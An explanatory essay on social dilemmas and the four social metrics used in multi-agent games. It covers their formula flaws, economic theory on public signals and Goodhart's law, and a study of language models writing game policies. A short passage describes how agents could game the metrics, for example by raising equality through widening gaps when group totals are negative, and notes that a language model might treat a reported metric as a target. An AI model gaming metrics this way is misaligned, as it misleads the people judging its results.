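# Do publicly reported social metrics change how agents behave in social dilemmas?

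## Social dilemmas and the four metrics

A social dilemma is a situation in which each participant gains by acting selfishly, though all would be better off if all cooperated. In overfishing, the textbook case, each boat gains by catching more fish, even though the fleet as a whole would do better if it caught fewer. Economists study such situations with people who play for small sums of money, and computer scientists study them with programs that learn by trial and error on a simulated map. Both need social metrics, which are numbers that describe how the whole group fared, because one player's score can rise while the group nears collapse. Researchers have long used these metrics to describe what groups did, but it is less clear what happens when the group's members can read them too.

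Suppose ten agents share an orchard. An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a person, a trained neural network or a hand-written program. Each apple is worth one point to whoever picks it. A round lasts 1,000 steps, after which a board shows four numbers: efficiency 2.1, equality 0.6, sustainability 310 and peace 9.4. Roughly, the group picked 2.1 apples per step, some agents got many more than others, most of the picking came early, and on average 9.4 agents were in play at any moment because rivals had knocked out the rest. In the next round, an agent that has read the board might conclude that the group strips the trees too soon, and slow down in the hope that others will too. It might try to raise one of the numbers, which is sometimes possible without making anyone better off. Or it might ignore the board, because its own score still depends only on the apples it picks.

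### Paying in and taking out

The simplest laboratory version of a social dilemma is the public goods game, in which players pay into a common pot that the experimenter multiplies and shares out equally. *Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment* reports an experiment with 182 male volunteers from a German university, in which groups of four played this game with 20 money units each. The experimenter multiplied the pot by 1.6 and gave each player a quarter of it, regardless of how much he had paid in.

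If all four players contribute their full 20 units, each ends up with 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps his 20. If three contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing, the three get 24 each and the free-rider gets 44, his own 20 plus the same 24. Each unit a player contributes returns only 0.4 of a unit to him, so he loses 0.6 no matter what the others do, while the group gains 0.6.

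*Conducting large, repeated, multi-game economic experiments using mobile platforms* gives the general form. Player $i$ starts with $\omega$ tokens, pays in $x_i$ of them, and earns

$$\pi_i = \omega - x_i + \beta \sum_{j=1}^{N} x_j$$

where $\beta$ is what each of the $N$ players gets back for every token in the pot. Paying nothing is always the selfish optimum when $\beta$ is below 1, and paying everything is best for the group when $N\beta$ is above 1. The experiment set $\beta$ at 0.3. In its groups of ten, with 20 tokens a head, full contribution would have brought each player 60 tokens, and a lone free-rider 74.

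In the other classic dilemma, players take from a shared resource instead of contributing to one. A common-pool resource, such as a fishery or a groundwater basin, is one that anyone can draw on and that can run out. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) separates the resource's stock (the fish in the sea) from its flow (the new fish each season). People harvest the flow, but its size depends on the stock, so a harvest that cuts into the stock makes every later harvest smaller. Whoever takes the fish gets the whole benefit but bears only a share of the damage. A person who recognizes this problem can't solve it alone, because the fish they leave will mostly go to others.

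An agent cooperates in a public goods game by taking an action that lowers its own reward, and cooperates over a common pool by holding back. A metric that helps a group hold back may therefore be of little use to a group that needs a volunteer.

### Gathering, Harvest and Cleanup

Both of these games can reduce cooperation to a single choice of how much to give or take. Real cooperation stretches over time, and Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, argued that it belongs to a whole policy, meaning the rule by which an agent picks its action in each situation. They gave a test for when a game played over many steps is a sequential social dilemma. Take a cooperative policy and a defecting one, let them play each other and themselves, and enter the long-run payoffs in a two-by-two table. The table has to meet these conditions:

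- Mutual cooperation pays more than mutual defection.
- Mutual cooperation pays more than being the one cooperator whom the other exploits.
- Mutual cooperation pays more than an even chance of exploiting and being exploited.
- Exploiting a cooperator pays more than mutual cooperation (greed), or mutual defection pays more than being exploited (fear), or both.

The Prisoner's Dilemma meets all of them, with both greed and fear present.

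Leibo and colleagues built a grid world called Gathering to study social dilemmas. Two agents collect apples worth 1 point each, and every apple comes back after a fixed number of steps. An agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove a rival from the game for a while. Hitting a rival earns no points directly; the only gain is having the apples to oneself. When the researchers made apples scarcer or the removal longer, the trained agents fired more. Because the apples always return, the agents can't permanently deplete them, and the group's losses come from fighting.

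Harvest, which Perolat and colleagues called the commons game, has an orchard that agents can destroy. The chance that an apple grows back at a given spot depends on how many apples remain within a short distance of it. The chance per step is 0.1 with more than four neighbouring apples, 0.01 with one or two, and zero with none, so a patch stripped of all its apples stays bare until the game resets. Agents have a "time-out" beam that removes a rival from play for 25 steps without directly taking points from either agent.

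Cleanup is a public goods game on a map. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) describes a map with an apple field and a separate river that slowly fills with waste. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up, and they stop growing above a certain level. Each episode begins just past that level, so no apples grow until an agent cleans the river. An agent isn't picking apples while it cleans, but the agents who stay in the field benefit from its work.

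The rules differ between papers, especially the rules for the beam. Hughes and colleagues replaced the time-out with a fine, so that when a shot hits, the shooter loses 1 point and the target loses 50. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026) uses a version of Cleanup in which a hit carries the same fine and also removes the target for 25 steps, and an agent loses a point each time it uses the cleaning beam. These rules determine whether an agent can finish with a negative score, and one of the four metrics breaks down when that happens. Harvest and Cleanup remain standard games, and *SocialJax* (2025), a software suite for testing learning agents, includes versions of both.

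### What the metrics were for

Perolat and colleagues introduced efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace as metrics for their own use, to "summarize group behavior and facilitate its analysis". Researchers can use the player's score to track learning in a single-player game, but not in a mixed-motive game. The agents never saw the metrics. Each agent received a window of pixels from the map around it and its own reward.

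Their main training run shows why one score wasn't enough. For roughly the first 900 episodes the agents acted at random, apples stayed plentiful, and the group did well largely by chance. Then the agents became good at harvesting and stripped the orchard partway through each episode. At the low point they collected less than half of what they had collected when acting at random. The group recovered from about episode 1,500 because agents had learned to shoot each other with a beam, which kept some of them out of the orchard at any given time and let the apples regrow. In a comparison run without the beam, sustainability ended up much lower. Efficiency and sustainability rose during the recovery while peace fell, so a researcher who tracked only peace would have mistaken the recovery for a decline.

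The definitions below assume $N$ agents and an episode of $T$ steps. Agent $i$ receives reward $r_t^i$ at step $t$, and its return $R^i$ is the sum of those rewards. When an episode involves chance, researchers average over several episodes.

**Efficiency** is the group's total reward per step:

$$U = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} R^i}{T}$$

The original text calls this an average over players, but the formula does not divide by $N$. A group of ten will therefore tend to score higher than a group of five, even if the members of both groups are equally successful.

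**Equality** is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality:

$$E = 1 - \frac{D}{2NW}, \qquad D = \sum_{i,j} |R^i - R^j|, \qquad W = \sum_{k} R^k$$

To compute equality, we add up the gaps between the returns of every pair of agents, counting each pair in both directions, to get $D$. We then divide $D$ by $2N$ times the group's total return $W$ and subtract the result from 1. If all returns are the same, $D$ is 0 and equality is 1.

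**Sustainability** is the average time at which agents collect their rewards:

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} t^i$$

where $t^i$ is the average number of the steps at which agent $i$ received a positive reward. Late collection serves as a sign that the resource lasted.

**Peace** is the average number of agents in play:

$$P = \frac{NT - \sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T} I(o_t^i)}{T}$$

where $I(o_t^i)$ is 1 if agent $i$ is in time-out at step $t$ and 0 if it isn't. With ten agents, peace runs from 0 to 10. The formula counts only agents in time-out, so a fine that leaves its target on the map doesn't lower it, and Hughes and colleagues dropped the metric. They used the letter P for the amount of waste the agents had cleaned.

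In most work since then, researchers have used the metrics to evaluate agents without showing them to the agents. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026), for instance, reports all four for a Harvest game with twelve agents, and calculates them from the game's original rewards even where the agents trained on altered ones.

### Two agents, ten steps

A very small orchard can illustrate the four metrics. Two agents play for ten steps, numbered 0 to 9, and neither ever fires a beam. They might play in one of three ways. Greedy agents each take an apple at steps 0, 1 and 2, after which the orchard is bare. Paced agents each take one at steps 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and the apples regrow fast enough to sustain this. Waiting agents each take one apple at the last step and none before.

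| | Apples per agent | Efficiency | Equality | Sustainability | Peace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 3 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Paced | 5 | 1.0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Waiting | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 9 | 2 |

Equality and peace are perfect in every row, so they don't help to choose between the rows. From greedy to paced, efficiency and sustainability rise together, which is the pattern the metric's inventors had in mind. From paced to waiting, sustainability rises to its highest value while efficiency falls to its lowest, because the sustainability formula includes when apples are collected but not how many.

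Sustainability also weights every agent equally, however few apples the agent collected. If one agent takes apples at steps 0, 1 and 2 and the other takes a single apple at step 9, their average collection times are 1 and 9, so sustainability is 5. That is the same as for the paced pair, though this pair collected four apples instead of ten. The average time is undefined for an agent that collects nothing.

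An agent that picks apples at an even pace throughout an episode has a sustainability of about half the episode's length, or about 500 in a 1,000-step game. A higher value indicates late picking more than careful picking. In Gallego's results for Gathering, for example, a simple learning program trained by Q-learning had the highest sustainability of all the methods compared, 508, and the lowest efficiency, 0.77. The best method reached an efficiency of 4.59 with a sustainability of 503. Apples in Gathering return on a timer, so the Q-learner's extra five points can't mean that it took better care of the orchard.

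### Equality below 0 and above 1

If one of $N$ agents takes everything, equality is $1/N$, which is 0.5 for two agents and 0.1 for ten. An equality of 0.5 is therefore the worst possible result for a pair that never loses points, but a middling one for a group of ten. Readers usually take equality to run from 0 to 1, and *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) states that range and adds that 0 means one agent has taken everything. Under the formula, equality in that case approaches 0 only in very large groups.

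That is a nuisance and no more. The serious trouble starts when returns can be negative.

| Returns of the two agents | Total | Equality |
|---|---|---|
| 8 and 2 | 10 | 0.7 |
| 5 and −4 | 1 | −3.5 |
| 3 and −4 | −1 | 4.5 |

In the first row the gap is 6, which the formula counts twice. Dividing 12 by 2 × 2 × 10 gives 0.3, so equality is 0.7. In the second row the gap is 9, but gains and losses nearly cancel, leaving a total of only 1. Dividing 18 by 4 gives 4.5, so equality is −3.5. In the third row the total is negative, which makes the fraction negative, and subtracting it from 1 raises equality to 4.5. That is far above the "perfect" score of 1, even though the two agents are 7 points apart.

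When the group's total is negative, inequality raises the equality score. For example, equality is 1 for two agents with −5 each, but 1.4 for two agents with −1 and −9.

This problem did not arise for Perolat and colleagues, because nobody can lose points in their game. It arose when others applied the formula to games where agents can lose points through fines and cleaning. In Gallego's Cleanup results, the equality of one language model's first-draft policies went as low as −15.9, which mostly indicates a total close to zero. Some of the published values are also hard to reconcile with the printed formula. The Q-learner's efficiency in Cleanup was negative across its whole listed range, so its equality should be 1 or more, but the listed values run from −0.37 to 1.00. Averaging over episodes may explain this, or the software may treat negative totals differently. It seems unwise to compare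 equality scores from Cleanup between papers.

Statisticians have long known about this problem because household incomes can also be negative. According to De Battisti, Porro and Vernizzi (2019), in *The Gini coefficient and the case of negative values*, the coefficient no longer measures concentration when some values are negative, but spread relative to the mean. They criticize the usual fixes. Replacing negative values with zeros would turn the pair 5 and −4 into 5 and 0, which hides the loss. Dropping the negative cases would leave only one member of that pair.

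Another fix is to divide by the sum of the absolute values of the returns, as *Individual and collective gains from cooperation and reciprocity* (2026) does for a Prisoner's Dilemma on a network. The resulting inequality index stays between 0 and 1, where 0 means equal returns. With two agents, however, it reaches its maximum whenever one return is positive and the other negative, so returns of 5 and −4 score the same as 0.1 and −0.1. Perhaps for this reason, the paper also reports the share of agents who have lost points overall, which is cruder but easier to read.

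Even where equality works as intended, it doesn't measure how well anyone is doing. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026) describes a Cleanup group in which everyone cleaned and nobody ate. Its equality was 1.00 and its efficiency was −2.87, a loss of about 287 points for each of the ten agents over 1,000 steps. The paper also measures the return of the worst-off agent, which exposes such cases and still works when returns are negative, but leaves out every other agent.

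### Shown to whom, and with what at stake

Researchers who see an equality of −3.5 can check the raw scores, but an agent that gets only the number can't. The details of how a metric is reported therefore matter a lot, and "reporting" can refer to very different arrangements.

Social metrics may be reported to a player or to the designer of the players' policies. A player who learns that the orchard is failing still has to decide alone whether to hold back, and the temptation not to is as strong as before. A designer who writes one program for all ten agents can send three of them to the river. Gallego says of his own experiments that a single shared program turns the dilemma into a scheduling problem, and that what looks like cooperation is joint planning. A metric may therefore be very useful to such a designer but no help to players who choose separately.

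The number may also describe the group or its individual members. After each round, players in the experiment on mobile platforms learned what the group had contributed and what they had earned. Players in the German experiment learned what each of the other three had contributed. Only the group figure is a social metric in the strict sense. If four players have contributed 60 units in total, they can't tell from that total whether everyone gave 15 or three gave 20 and one gave nothing. Individual figures show who gave what, which makes it possible to copy, shame or punish a particular person.

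A reported metric is shown to agents but does not enter their reward, while a rewarded metric affects their reward, their pay or the sanctions they face. The board in the orchard shows a reported metric as long as points come only from apples. If the owner starts to pay a bonus whenever equality passes 0.9, equality becomes a rewarded metric, and the ten agents can collect the bonus by picking one apple each and then stopping. Hughes and colleagues went further by designing inequity-averse agents, which lose reward whenever their recent earnings differ from those of the others.

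A metric that the rules only report can still affect what players earn. In the German experiment, the payoff formula didn't penalise low contributions, but after seeing the figures players could spend their own money to punish one another, and this made low contributions costly.

Efficiency differs from the other three metrics because it is the agents' average return in different units. With ten agents and 1,000 steps, for example, an efficiency of 2.75 is an average return of 275. Gallego showed all four metrics to a language model that wrote the agents' program, but still instructed it to maximise reward per agent. The model was therefore already trying to raise efficiency, whereas equality, sustainability and peace were reported to it without being part of its objective.

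## How a published number can coordinate agents or become their target

In the simplest public goods game, a published number about the group should not change the behavior of a player who cares only about money. If each token in the pot gives each player a return of 0.4, she loses 0.6 of every token she contributes, whatever the others do. Her best choice is to give nothing, whether the reported average is 5 tokens or 15.

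Repeating the game a known number of times doesn't help if all the players are like her. Nobody gives in the last round, so nothing that happens in the round before can affect it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

This null case depends on two assumptions. One is that an agent's best choice doesn't depend on what others do, which is true of this game but not of every social dilemma. In Cleanup, an agent might gain by cleaning when the river's pollution is just above the level at which apples stop growing, but lose by cleaning when pollution is far above that level. Even a purely selfish agent could then use a published number about the river to decide whether to clean.

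The other assumption is that players understand the rules. In *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) asked 616 participants at a Swiss university whether someone who wants to maximise earnings in a single round should consider what the others contribute. Only 25% correctly answered no. Before the main game, 82% had also contributed to a pot they shared with computers that played at random, where no other person could benefit.

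### Giving because others give

Many people give more when others give more, which economists call conditional cooperation. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, measured this among 140 students in Zurich, who played in groups of four. Each student filled in a table showing how much they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20 tokens. A random draw made one table in each group binding, so the answers could cost real money. Fischbacher and Gächter classed 55% of participants as conditional cooperators and 23% as free-riders, who entered zero throughout. Another 12% matched the others up to a point and then gave less, and the rest fitted no type. Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation*, pooled 17 replications with more than 7,000 observations and again found that conditional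 cooperation was the most common pattern.

A published average gives a conditional cooperator a reason to contribute, but it can also give her a reason to stop. Suppose that every player gives 80% of the last reported average. If the average starts at 10 tokens, it falls to 8, then 6.4, and after ten rounds it is about 1.1. The report is accurate every time, and everyone in the group is willing to give as long as others do. More generally, let $g_t$ be the average in round $t$ and let each player follow the rule

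$$g_{t+1} = \alpha + k\,g_t$$

where $k$ is the share of the last average that players match and $\alpha$ is what they give regardless. Full matching, with $k = 1$ and $\alpha = 0$, keeps giving wherever it started. When $k$ is between 0 and 1, giving moves towards $\alpha/(1-k)$. For the 80% rule that is zero. If players add 2 tokens to the 80%, it is 10, and a group that starts at 4 climbs towards it. Whether reports of the average drag giving down or hold it up can therefore depend on a small amount that people give unconditionally.

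The Zurich participants were closer to the first kind of group. Their average table had $\alpha = 0.956$ and $k = 0.425$, which leads to contributions of about 1.7 tokens. In simulations that began at 8 tokens, as the real groups did, contributions stayed stable under full matching but fell when players used the real tables. They also fell when every simulated player used the average table, so free-riders sped up the decline but weren't necessary for it.

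How fast contributions fell also depended on how much players relied on the latest number. In each round, participants' beliefs about the others were roughly a weighted average of what the others had just contributed (weight 0.42) and their own previous belief (0.57). Simulated players who expected the last average to recur cut their contributions much faster than the real participants. A program that treats each reported average as a forecast of the next one might do the same.

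An average also doesn't show what has gone wrong. In a group of ten, the average contribution falls by a fifth each round if everyone gives 80% of the previous round's average. It falls by the same amount if eight players match that average and two give nothing. Punishing the two would help in the second group, but there is nobody to single out in the first. Gallego uses the term "feedback aliasing" for the same problem with rewards, where different failures produce the same score.

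Burton-Chellew and Guérin doubt that conditional cooperation explains the decline at all. They had fixed groups of four play nine rounds and varied the feedback. Contributions fell by 1.9 percentage points per round among players who saw only what others had contributed, and by 3.6 among players who saw only their own earnings. Showing players their earnings as well as the contributions sped up the decline, although anyone who understood the rules could have calculated the earnings from the contributions. The researchers conclude that most players were learning that giving doesn't pay.

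Their evidence that earnings matter is strong, but their evidence that other people's contributions don't matter is weaker, because it rests on a comparison with only 21 groups that received no feedback. Contributions fell an estimated 0.9 points per round faster with contribution figures than without feedback, with a 95% interval from about 2.2 points faster to 0.5 points slower. The comparison could easily have missed a moderate effect. Still, some of what looks like fairness in the Zurich tables may be a mistaken belief that matching others is profitable. A published average could influence both fair-minded and mistaken players, but its effect on the mistaken ones should fade as they learn the game.

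### Threats that depend on a public signal

Even a selfish player who understands the rules may respond to the published number if the group plays repeatedly and no round is known to be the last. Suppose all four players contribute 20 tokens as long as the last published total was 80, and contribute nothing in any later round once it falls below 80. Each player earns 32 tokens a round while everyone cooperates. A player who cheats by contributing nothing earns 44 tokens in that round but only 20 in each later one, so they gain 12 tokens at first and then lose 12 every round. Cheating brings no net gain if players value each round at least half as much as the one before.

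The threat works only if everyone can see the total. In this game players could calculate it from their earnings, and publishing it would then add nothing. Publishing it becomes useful when earnings arrive late or depend partly on luck.

Such threats also do harm when bad luck triggers them. Green and Porter (1984) studied a cartel whose members see the market price but not one another's output. A low price may mean that a member secretly produced too much, or that demand was weak. In their model, firms respond to any price below a set level by competing hard for a while, then restricting output again. Price wars therefore break out whenever demand is weak enough, even though no firm cheats. The firms have to fight them because cheating would otherwise be profitable.

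In an invented example, the four players learn their earnings only at the end, and a board shows green or red after each round. Red appears 10% of the time when everyone contributes and 60% of the time when one player withholds everything. Players value each round 10% less than the one before. Uninterrupted cooperation is then worth 120 tokens more to each player than a game in which nobody ever contributes. If the first red light ends cooperation for good, that gain falls to about 63 tokens. If players instead suspend cooperation for four rounds after each red light, the shortest punishment that deters cheating, the gain is about 92. In both cases, all of the loss comes from punishing groups in which everyone contributed.

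Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994) worked out when patient players can avoid most of this loss. Roughly, the public signal must be informative enough to distinguish one player's cheating from another's. The group can then shift future gains from the likely cheat to the others, instead of destroying gains for everyone. A group total usually isn't informative enough, so individual contribution figures are much more useful here than any of the four social metrics.

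Players will not necessarily use the signal this way. If they all expect the others to contribute nothing regardless of what the board shows, each player's best response is to contribute nothing too.

### When a noisy number does harm

Agents can also put too much weight on a public number, even when nobody is trying to exploit anyone. Morris and Shin's *Social Value of Public Information* (2002) models agents who each want their choice to be close to both the true state of the world and the choices of others. The idea comes from John Maynard Keynes, who compared the stock market to a newspaper beauty contest in which readers win by picking the faces that most other readers pick.

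Let $\theta$ be the truth, for example the amount of fruit that an orchard can safely yield. Agent $i$ has a private estimate $x_i$ and can see a public estimate $y$. Both are right on average, and all their errors are independent. The precision of an estimate is 1 divided by the variance of its error; call it $b$ for the private estimates and $a$ for the public one. The agent puts weight $r$, between 0 and 1, on matching the others and $1-r$ on matching the truth. Its best choice is

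$$c_i = (1-r)\,E_i[\theta] + r\,E_i[\bar{c}]$$

where $E_i$ stands for what agent $i$ expects and $\bar{c}$ is the average choice. When everyone reasons this way, the result is

$$c_i = \frac{a\,y + b(1-r)\,x_i}{a + b(1-r)}$$

An agent interested only in the truth would weight the two estimates by their precisions, $a$ and $b$. Here the private estimate counts for less, by the factor $1-r$. The public estimate helps an agent guess the truth and also what the others will do, since they have all seen it too. Its error therefore enters everyone's choice at once. The expected squared distance between an agent's choice and the truth is

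$$\frac{a + b(1-r)^2}{\left(a + b(1-r)\right)^2}$$

Morris and Shin measure welfare by this distance, and a smaller distance means higher welfare. The contest to match others doesn't count toward welfare because one agent's gain there is another's loss. The table uses $r = 0.8$ and $b = 1$.

| Precision of public estimate ($a$) | Weight agents put on it | Expected squared error | Error if agents weighted by precision |
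|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no report) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.12 | 0.38 | 1.56 | 0.89 |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.50 |

A public estimate with a precision of only 0.12 makes the agents' choices over 50% worse than no report at all, because they give it too much weight. If they had given it the small weight its precision warrants, it would have improved their choices. At a precision of 0.6, their choices are as good as with no report, and a public estimate as good as the private ones clearly improves them.

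Svensson (2006), in a comment also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, accepted the model but argued that readers had drawn the wrong lesson from it. Making the public estimate slightly more precise does harm only if $a/b$ is below $(2r-1)(1-r)$. That requires $r$ to be above 0.5, and because the expression never exceeds 1/8, it also requires the public estimate's error variance to be more than eight times that of a private one. He thought this very unlikely for central banks, the main case under discussion, because they spend far more on data than any private agent. Publishing is also better than not publishing whenever $a$ exceeds $b(2r-1)$, so publishing an estimate at least as precise as the private ones is always better than publishing nothing.

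Morris, Shin and Tong accepted these conclusions in a reply with the same title. They added that the hurdle approaches $b$ when agents care mostly about matching one another, and that errors may not be independent. In their example, two agents share a mistaken piece of conventional wisdom, and a central bank can publish either its best estimate, which contains some of the same mistake, or a cruder one that doesn't. With one plausible-looking choice of numbers, the squared error is about 0.39 with the better estimate and 0.35 with the cruder one. Svensson preferred another value, for which the better estimate gives the smaller error.

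Svensson's argument seems to carry over to most reported social metrics, because an agent in Harvest sees only a small window of the map, while the metrics cover the whole group. The exception is a metric that is a bad guide to what agents need to know, such as equality in a game where gains and losses nearly cancel. Agents might follow such a metric because they expect others to.

Later theoretical papers reach different conclusions about when public information improves welfare. If private information takes resources to acquire, a public report gives agents a reason to gather less of it, and *Impacts of Public Information on Flexible Information Acquisition* (2022) finds that welfare can then fall even when $r$ is below 0.5. *Optimal and Robust Disclosure of Public Information* (2022), however, proves that more public information always improves the worst-case expected welfare in the beauty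 contest game. *Network Heterogeneity and Value of Information* (2025) finds that the pattern of who interacts with whom can reverse the sign of the effect.

Agents in the model who knew the truth would each make the choice that is best for everyone, so the model isn't a social dilemma. In a dilemma, accurate news can be harmful too. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), a survey of how people learn from one another's choices, gives the example of a bank whose depositors all benefit if nobody rushes to withdraw. Disclosure can sometimes set off a run. An accurate report that the orchard is nearly bare could likewise prompt agents to grab the last apples.

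In some dilemmas, agents also have no wish to match others. If three cleaners are enough for the river, an agent would rather stay in the field when others go. Morris and Shin show that agents who want to differ rely too heavily on their private information instead. *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information* (Angeletos and Pavan, 2007) analyses a wider class of games and confirms that choices respond more strongly to public information when agents gain from acting alike.

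### From a report to a target

In the cases described so far, the published number changes agents' beliefs but not their aims. Agents can also start trying to raise the number itself. In a 1975 discussion of British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once policymakers rely on it for control. Goodhart's law is usually stated more broadly, as the claim that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

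Holmström and Milgrom (1991) explained one way this can happen. In their multitask model, an employee divides effort between several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. Suppose a worker picks fruit and prunes trees, and the value of the orchard is the hours he spends picking multiplied by the hours he spends pruning. He is willing to work ten hours for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how he divides them, so he spends five on each, as the owner asks. The orchard's value is then 25. The owner can measure only picking and starts to pay a bonus for it. The worker now works twelve hours and spends them all picking. Because he does no pruning, the orchard's value falls to zero, even though the time spent picking has more than doubled.

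Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer should sometimes pay a fixed wage even when one task can be measured well. Their reasoning also bears on metrics that aren't tied to pay. Because this worker doesn't mind how he divides his time, even a slight wish to see the picking figure rise would lead him to spend all ten hours picking. A worker with strong habits or a real interest in the trees would need a stronger reason to change how he works.

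The social metrics can fail as targets in several ways:

- **Luck.** The group with the highest score out of a hundred probably had good luck as well as good policies, so its next score will tend to be lower.
- **Extremes.** Late picking usually means that the trees have lasted, but sustainability is highest when everyone waits until the final step.
- **Cause and effect.** Peace may accompany good management without producing it. When Perolat and colleagues took away the beam, nobody could be knocked out, and the orchard fared worse.
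- **Gaming.** An agent may look for flaws in the formula. When the group's total is negative, for instance, widening the gap between agents raises equality.

The damage from targeting a published number depends on how strongly agents optimise for it. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that an imperfect objective can track what its designer wants under mild optimisation and work against it under strong optimisation, and that nobody can locate the turning point in advance. The argument concerns the objectives used to train AI systems, which exert pressure at every step of training, whereas a published number exerts none by itself.

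An agent needs some reason to care about a merely reported number before it will treat that number as a target. It may already value what the number measures, as someone who dislikes inequality would when shown an equality score of 0.6. It may infer that someone is judging it by the number. An employee might reasonably assume that a manager who posts a figure on the wall wants it to rise, and a language model might interpret a metric in its instructions the same way. Or the agent may expect later consequences, such as a bonus, punishment from other players or a change in the rules.

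An agent that targets the metric must also be able to move it. One agent among ten has little influence on a group average, but a designer who writes the program for all ten has a great deal. Even then, if the easiest way to raise the sustainability score is to let the trees recover, an agent that chases the score will do what the metric's inventors hoped. Over-optimisation can occur only if there is an easier way to score highly than letting the trees recover.

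### What the two readings predict

If agents use reported metrics to coordinate, the metrics should help only to the extent that they provide useful information. If agents treat the metrics as targets instead, the effect should depend on which number they see and whether they think it counts.

| Test | Coordination signal | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Show an accurate metric | Agents' choices fit together better, and welfare usually rises | The metric rises, whether or not welfare does |
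| Compare outcomes that agents were not shown | They tend to improve too | They lag behind or get worse |
| Show equality instead of peace | The more informative number helps more | Whichever number agents see rises most |
| Show agents something they already know | Little or no effect, unless it reveals that others know it too | The effect remains |
| Hint that someone will judge the result | Little difference | A stronger effect |

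In the null case, agents behave the same whether or not the number is published, apart from chance differences. This is the natural prediction for selfish agents who understand a linear public goods game and won't meet again.

Some results could mean either that agents used a published metric to coordinate or that they made it their target. A rise in efficiency doesn't distinguish the two, because most agents were already trying to raise their reward. Changes in equality, sustainability or peace are better evidence when checked against total payoffs and the worst-off agent's return.

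Welfare can fall after reporting even when agents aren't trying to raise the reported number. Conditional cooperators give less when they learn that others gave little, and agents in the Morris and Shin model make worse choices when they rely on a noisy report. The sign of over-optimisation is that the reported metric rises while welfare stays flat or falls.

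## Metrics shown to language models that write game policies

The most direct test of these predictions so far is an experiment in Gallego's *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, first released in March 2026. A language model wrote a program for playing Gathering or Cleanup, ten agents ran it, and the model then revised it using the results. In one condition, the model received only the agents' average reward before each revision. In the other, it also received measures of the group's efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace.

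On average, the programs did at least as well when the model had the metrics, and considerably better in Cleanup. Gallego concludes that the metrics served as a coordination signal and did not lead the model to pursue fairness too far. The claim about fairness is better supported than the claim about coordination, which rests on three runs per condition and lacks the controls that would show why the metrics helped.

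### Write, play, revise

The model first receives a fixed description of the game, which covers the map, the actions and their penalties, the variables a program may read, and some ready-made functions, such as one that finds the shortest path to an apple. The description also includes a working example program that sends an agent to the nearest apple and never makes it clean or fire. The model then writes a Python function that takes the state of the game and an agent's number, from 0 to 9, and returns that agent's next action.

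Because the function takes the agent's number, the same code can send agents 0, 1 and 2 to the river and the rest to the orchard. Unlike the agents that Perolat and colleagues trained, the program can read the whole map, including every patch of waste and every agent's position.

Software then checks the code for forbidden operations and runs it for 50 steps to catch errors. If the code fails, the model gets the error message and tries again, with up to three attempts in total. A program that passes controls all ten agents in five runs of 1,000 steps, each with a different random seed, a number that fixes the game's chance events. The model then revises its code three times, each time using the previous version and its results.

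In both conditions, Gallego instructs the model to write "a policy that maximizes per-agent reward" and tells it that all agents will run its code. The prompt for the first draft is also identical. From the first revision on, the model receives its previous code and the mean reward per agent in the reward-only condition. The other condition adds the four metrics with a short definition of each. Equality, for example, is defined as "fairness of reward distribution, 1.0 = perfectly equal". Gallego presents the metrics as background information, so they were reported but not rewarded.

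Efficiency is the mean reward in different units, so the only new numbers for the model were equality, sustainability and peace. Any effect of the metrics must have come from those three or from the definitions.

### Better results in Cleanup, little change in Gathering

Gallego tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, with three independent runs for each combination of model, game and condition. The table gives his averages, with the lowest and highest values in brackets.

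| Game and model | Feedback | Efficiency | Equality | Sustainability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering, Claude | Reward only | 3.47 (3.39 to 3.56) | 0.72 (0.61 to 0.87) | 403 (314 to 500) |
| | Reward and metrics | 3.53 (1.60 to 4.58) | 0.84 (0.63 to 0.94) | 453 (356 to 502) |
| Gathering, Gemini | Reward only | 4.58 (4.48 to 4.63) | 0.97 (0.97 to 0.97) | 503 (502 to 503) |
| | Reward and metrics | 4.59 (4.50 to 4.65) | 0.97 (0.97 to 0.97) | 503 (501 to 505) |
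| Cleanup, Claude | Reward only | 1.14 (1.04 to 1.32) | −0.47 (−0.66 to −0.11) | 233 (225 to 245) |
| | Reward and metrics | 1.37 (1.16 to 1.73) | 0.09 (−0.15 to 0.55) | 295 (209 to 456) |
| Cleanup, Gemini | Reward only | 1.79 (1.16 to 2.57) | 0.13 (−0.47 to 0.47) | 386 (186 to 503) |
| | Reward and metrics | 2.75 (1.44 to 3.49) | 0.54 (0.33 to 0.67) | 433 (297 to 501) |

In Cleanup, efficiency with the metrics was 54% higher for Gemini and 20% higher for Claude. In Gathering, the averages barely differed, but Claude's results varied much more with the metrics. Its best result was a full point higher than its best without them, and its worst was less than half its worst without them.

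Revising the programs raised efficiency more than adding the metrics did. In Cleanup, first drafts had an average efficiency of −1.01 for Claude and 0.45 for Gemini. Three revisions in which the models saw only the reward raised efficiency by 2.15 for Claude and 1.34 for Gemini, and showing them the metrics as well added another 0.23 and 0.96. Gallego also tried an automatic method that rewrites the prompt instead of the program. With Gemini and reward alone, it reached an efficiency of only 0.77.

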